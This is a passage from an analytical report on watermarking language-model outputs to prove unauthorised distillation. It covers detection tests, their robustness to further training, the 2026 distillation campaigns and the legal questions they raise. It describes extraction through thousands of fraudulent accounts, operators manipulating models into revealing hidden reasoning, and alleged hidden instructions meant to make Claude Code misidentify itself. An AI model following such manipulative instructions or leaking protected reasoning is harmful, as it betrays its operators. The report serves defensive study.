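If the stand-in gives "so" a probability of 60%, "thus" 30% and "hence" 10%, and only "so" and "hence" are green, then $L$ is 0.7. The changes are 0.18 for "so", −0.21 for "thus" and 0.03 for "hence". Most of the positive change goes to "so", the green word that a student is already likely to use.

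In tests on mathematics, conversation and programming, this gave stronger evidence than the standard green list for the same loss of quality. It also worked when the stand-in was a Qwen model and the student was a Llama model. But in the example that Xu and colleagues highlight, the p-value improved only from 0.09 to 0.01, which is far too weak to support an accusation. The evidence also weakened when the student's training data included more unmarked text. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the answers given to customers whose queries look like extraction. This would spare other customers the loss of quality but miss a thief whose queries look ordinary.

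Some watermarks avoid most of this loss of quality by using the secret key to guide the random choice between tokens, while keeping each token's overall probability the same. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that student models trained on its watermarked answers gained 10 to 15 percentage points on GSM8K and did not differ significantly from those trained on unmarked answers. The watermark therefore does not discourage copying, but the thief also sees no drop in quality that could reveal it.

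Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, used TextSeal in the largest test of this kind. They note that Anthropic has watermarked the text of Claude models released since August 2026, so the question now affects commercial services. Their method looks for the watermark's effect on a model's training instead of counting individual tokens:

1. The owner generates answers with the real key and with 999 decoy keys that the service never used.
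2. For each set of answers, a small unmarked model computes a gradient, the direction in which its weights would have to move to make those answers more likely. The owner does the same with the suspect model's answers.
3. The owner removes the directions that unmarked models have in common, which mostly reflect the task.
4. The owner ranks all 1,000 keys by how closely their remaining direction matches that of the suspect model.

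If $S(k)$ is the match for key $k$, $k^*$ is the real key and $M$ is the number of decoys, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{j : S(k_j) \ge S(k^*)\}}{M+1}$$

If a model never learned from the watermarked text, the real key is no more likely to rank first than any decoy, so it does so in only about 1 in 1,000 tests. This holds however the model behaves, provided the owner drew the real key at random and did not choose it to suit that model. Stronger evidence requires more decoys, and each decoy requires another set of answers from the teacher.

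Chang and colleagues distilled a 14-billion-weight reasoning model into 1,200 student models for each of three window lengths. The students covered 24 designs from several companies. The table shows the share of students that Chang and colleagues caught at a false positive rate of one in 1,000, alongside the share caught by a version of Sander and colleagues' test that uses only the suspect model's answers.

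| Window | Chang and colleagues | Sander and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 79% | 29% |
| Middle | 66% | 12% |
| Longest | 45% | 1.3% |

With the shortest window, the new test caught every student built on Llama 3.1, even though the teacher was based on Qwen. Most of the students it missed had learned little mathematics, and Chang and colleagues conclude that a thief can escape detection only by giving up the ability they wanted to copy. However, with the longest window, the test caught only 24% of one type of Qwen student, although these students solved 87% of GSM8K problems.

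Detection depended heavily on the share of training answers that carried the watermark. With the longest window and a false positive rate of 1%, the test did no better than chance when the share was at most 10%, and detected more than 90% of student models once it reached 75%. A 10% share was enough for Sander and colleagues, but theirs amounted to about 10,000 instructions and answers, compared with only 190 answers in the newer study. Their watermark also pushed the model towards green tokens more strongly. Because of these differences, neither study gives owners a single minimum percentage.

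Detection was again much harder when the test questions covered a different subject from the training data. When Chang and colleagues asked student models trained on mathematics about programming or everyday topics, the new test usually found no evidence of copying. A negative result on one subject therefore does not rule out copying on another.

### Training that continues after distillation

Most of these tests examine the student as soon as distillation ends, but a serious competitor would probably keep training it. One way to do so is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers to a problem and training makes the successful ones more likely. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that distillation followed by reinforcement learning produced better models than either method alone, so a capable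 thief has good reason to use both.

One experiment tested a defence that alters a teacher's answers so that students learn less from them. The defence seemed to work immediately after distillation, because the students did worse than one trained on unaltered answers. After reinforcement learning, the gap almost disappeared unless the alterations were so strong that they ruined the teacher's answers too. The experiment shows that a result measured immediately after distillation may not last, but it did not involve watermarks, which could fail for different reasons.

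The few watermark tests that continue past this point give mixed results. Sander and colleagues trained a student on data that was 10% watermarked, then fine-tuned it on human-written text. The p-value rose from about $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$, which is still strong evidence. However, the owner needed the student's token probabilities to obtain it.

Chang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely weakened the watermark. At a false positive rate of 5%, their test still identified every student, for all three window lengths. Storing the weights in 8 bits or deleting 10% of them also made little difference. They explain the result for reinforcement learning by comparing how the weights moved. Training on watermarked answers moves a student's weights in a direction specific to the key, and reinforcement learning hardly moves them along that direction.

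Ordinary fine-tuning on unmarked answers made the watermark much harder to detect. With the shortest window, the same test detected it in only 33% of students after further training on multilingual mathematics and in 3% after training on general reasoning, which is no better than chance. The older token-counting test detected it in 63% and 39%, so an owner would be wise to run both. A test with access to the weights still detected it in 99% and 92%, but it used the thief's training texts, which an owner is unlikely to have.

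A thief can also use a model as a judge and train a student model on its scores alone. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a watermark hidden in such scores, which favour certain forms of answer and ways of solving a problem. The student models learned these preferences. The watermark remained detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more than that training did.

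## What known distillation campaigns show about proof of copying

Researchers simulated the thieves in all of those experiments. In 2026, US companies and government agencies accused real developers of distilling American models without permission. Most of the evidence they described came from the accounts that had sent the queries. Such evidence can show who collected a model's answers, and a watermark could then help show that a particular model was trained on them.

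### The February disclosures

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation campaigns in February 2026. Google's example involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). OpenAI told a congressional committee that employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had used third-party routers to get around access restrictions (quoted in Just Security, *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*).

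The most detailed report of these campaigns is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | What linked the queries to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
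| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Many of the queries would have looked harmless on their own. In Anthropic's approximate example, the prompt tells the model to act as an expert data analyst. Variations of this prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Resellers made the pattern harder to see. One ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction queries with other customers' requests.

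Anthropic described the account records but did not publish them. It mentioned "behavioral fingerprinting", which here means recognising extraction from patterns in queries. It did not report testing any finished DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax model for a planted mark.

If the records are as Anthropic described them, they are good evidence of who queried its models but weaker evidence of how the answers were used. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) found strong evidence that Chinese companies were using distillation, but wrote that public information did not show how much it had helped them. Toner heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and is a former OpenAI board member.

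### The September accusations

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

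Unlike Anthropic's statement, the advisory connects the answers to particular products. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 and data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2. But the entries for Moonshot and DeepSeek do not explain how the agencies traced the answers to the finished models.

The DeepSeek entry also has inconsistent dates. It lists twelve US models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025. Either the period or the list must be wrong. The accusation could still be true, but the error is a reason to want to see the underlying records.

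SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies present no direct evidence that the Chinese government directed the campaigns. The agencies infer that it was "likely" aware of them.

On 30 September, OpenAI reported a campaign to obtain the normally hidden reasoning that its models write while working on a task. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that the operators manipulated the models into reproducing this reasoning in a visible form. It stresses that they did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into stored conversations. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. It had counted 15,000 suspicious users by the time it stopped the operation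 on 28 July.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working for Moonshot. It published no technical evidence for that attribution and told CyberScoop it was withholding further information for security reasons.

This secrecy is understandable, since publishing the clues would teach the next group how to avoid detection, but it leaves outsiders with nothing to check. A watermark test might be easier to share, because the owner could give the secret key to a neutral examiner to test the suspect model. Some of the accused companies, including Moonshot, release their models openly, so an examiner could use the stronger tests that need token probabilities on those models.

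A model's description of itself would be weak proof of copying, because the name it gives can be changed by instructions or by ordinary training text in which chatbots introduce themselves. The agencies allege that MiniMax used hidden instructions to try to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, treat itself as a MiniMax product.

### The replies

An April memo described industrial-scale distillation by foreign entities, most of them based in China. The Chinese Embassy in Washington called the White House's accusations "pure slander." In July, a White House adviser accused Moonshot of stealing US technology to build Kimi K3. China rejected that claim too and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

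Moonshot employee Randy Xian gave a more specific answer in a sarcastic post quoted by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. He pointed out that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, which would have given Moonshot 15 days to train a new frontier model.

This is a good objection to any suggestion that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers alone, but it is weaker against the claim that Moonshot used them for part of the training. Distillation is only one part of a longer training process, as Toner notes, and a developer with a nearly finished model might add new answers in the last stage. Anthropic reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Xian's reply also leaves out the older models that Moonshot allegedly distilled. Still, the burden of proof is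 on the accusers, and other AI experts quoted by Shen criticised them for making the claim without evidence.

Anthropic's watermark can't resolve the argument over K3 because Fable 5 came out in July, and Chang and colleagues report the watermark in Claude models released since August 2026. It could matter in disputes over later models.

No trigger watermark settled any of these cases. The two from 2024, the leaked Mistral model and Llama3-V, did not need one because nobody disputed the copying.

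### Degraded answers and marked answers

The agencies recommend three immediate actions: detecting suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers, and sharing intelligence between companies. The stated aim of altering answers is to "attenuate the payoffs" of distillation, though the technique sounds similar to watermarking. SecureWorld describes the suggested changes as shallower reasoning, alternative routes to a correct answer, and variations in style, made without telling the user. It also lists rate limits, access controls, output obfuscation and adversarial testing among the mitigations. None of the measures in SecureWorld's account is a watermark.

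Degrading answers makes them less useful for training, while marking them leaves a pattern the owner can look for later. A mark therefore has to follow a rule the owner has recorded, such as a secret key, and appear consistently enough for a student model to learn it. Random variations in a service's style would mostly cancel out and leave nothing to test for, but the same variations could serve as a watermark, much like the sentence structures in *The Shape of Ownership*, if a key determined the style for each kind of question.

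Watermarks may also outlast degraded answers, since reinforcement learning undid the effect of some degraded answers but barely weakened the watermark that Chang and colleagues tested. Javaheri and colleagues also report that data easily obtained from current APIs improved a student model's reasoning as much as data from more sophisticated attacks that recover the full hidden reasoning. OpenAI could therefore close the loophole used in July and still lose much of what it wanted to protect.

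Both measures affect honest customers whom the owner mistakes for distillers. A company running a large benchmark can look much like one collecting training data. If the owner degrades the answers, the customer gets worse results and doesn't know why. A watermark that preserves quality would do the customer less harm. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes a defence that combines model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement.

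### What a match would prove in law

At best, a positive watermark test shows that the suspect model probably derives from the owner's model or learned from its answers. Whether that was unlawful depends on what the suspect model's developer had permission to do, how it got the answers, and whether the law protects those answers.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, distinguishes adversarial distillation from authorised distillation, such as distillation within a company or under a permissive licence. A watermark can pass to the student model in both cases, so a positive test would not show whether the distillation was authorised.

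All three US companies concluded that the campaigns breached their terms of service, which Toner describes as a contractual violation. Breach of contract is probably the simplest claim to state, but an owner also has to show who agreed to the contract. When a developer buys access through a reseller, the reseller may have opened the account and accepted the terms. Account records can help link the developer to the reseller's account, which a watermark in the finished model cannot do.

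**Trade secrets.** Toner suggests that if distillation lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data, a court could treat it as acquiring trade secrets by improper means. Just Security favours sanctions against the Chinese companies, but still calls it a "novel question" whether extracted outputs qualify as trade secrets. The claim looks weak for ordinary answers, since the owner sells them to anyone. It looks stronger for the hidden reasoning in OpenAI's July case, because OpenAI had tried to keep that secret. A watermark in the visible answers would not show that anyone had taken the hidden reasoning.

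**Unauthorised access.** Just Security says the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers, may fit better because the operators used fraudulent credentials. The evidence for this charge would again come mainly from the accounts. US prosecutors would also struggle to enforce an indictment against people in China.

Karim (2026), a business lecturer at Monash University Malaysia, argues in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that training on a model's answers does not infringe copyright under traditional doctrine. Copyright protects human expression, and the US court in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* confirmed that a work needs a human author. Karim compares distillation to a student attending every public lecture by a brilliant professor and building a condensed course from the notes.

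The comparison is more accurate about the learning than about how access was obtained. A student who entered the lectures under thousands of false names would have broken the university's rules even if the notes were lawful. US officials put more weight on the access, and one called Moonshot's alleged conduct a "heist" of intellectual property. Several experts quoted by Shen reject that description because nobody holds copyright in the outputs. The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since a developer can breach a contract without infringing copyright.

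Critics also see a double standard. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that US developers face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations over their own training data. The lawsuits may weaken the developers' moral case, but they have no bearing on whether a suspect model learned from the developers' models.

Some government action requires less proof than a lawsuit. To put a company on the Entity List, which restricts exports to it, US officials need only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it threatens national security or foreign policy interests. Just Security argues that the published evidence about accounts already appears to meet this standard. A watermark would matter more if a court had to decide whether a particular product was a copy.

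### Marks inherited through public text

People post chatbot answers on websites, in forums and in public datasets. A developer who collects text from the internet may therefore train on a competitor's marked answers without querying its model.

The risk depends on the kind of watermark. A trigger with a fixed reply should rarely spread this way, because the public text won't contain the secret phrase unless somebody reveals it. A statistical watermark is more likely to spread because every answer carries it. With a long window, the test by Chang and colleagues missed small shares of marked training text, so a developer whose data contains only traces of it has some protection. But the total amount also matters, and a tiny fraction of a large web crawl could still contain millions of marked answers.

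A model can also pick up a watermark indirectly, by being trained on the outputs of a copy. When Mei and colleagues copied a copy of their watermarked classifier, the second copy also had the watermark. If language-model watermarks behave similarly, a developer who lawfully trains on the answers of an openly released model could inherit a watermark from a company it has never dealt with.

A low false positive rate does not exclude these explanations. Let $M$ be a match, $E$ extraction and $I$ innocent inheritance. Then

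$$\frac{P(E \mid M)}{P(I \mid M)} = \frac{P(M \mid E)}{P(M \mid I)} \times \frac{P(E)}{P(I)}$$

Suppose extracted copies pass the test 80% of the time, models accidentally exposed to marked text pass 20% of the time, and models with no exposure pass once in 1,000 tests. An extracted copy is then 800 times as likely to pass as an unexposed model, but only four times as likely as an accidentally exposed one. If accidental exposure seemed four times as likely as extraction before the test, the two are equally likely after a model passes.

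The owner can narrow the possibilities by checking when the suspect model was trained and whether the mark is concentrated in subjects the suspicious accounts asked about. It would be better to mark answers to suspected distillers with a separate key, much as Xu, Robey and colleagues propose marking only the answers to queries that look like extraction. Ordinary customers would not receive text marked with that key, so little of it should reach the public internet by accident.

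A separate key for each account would probably not work, because each account receives too few responses to carry the mark. The 4,000 users OpenAI noticed in late July sent an average of four prompts each over two days, and the accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure averaged fewer than 700 exchanges. The owner would have to recognise the accounts as a group during the campaign and give them all the same key, so it would need good evidence linking the accounts before it could plant the mark.
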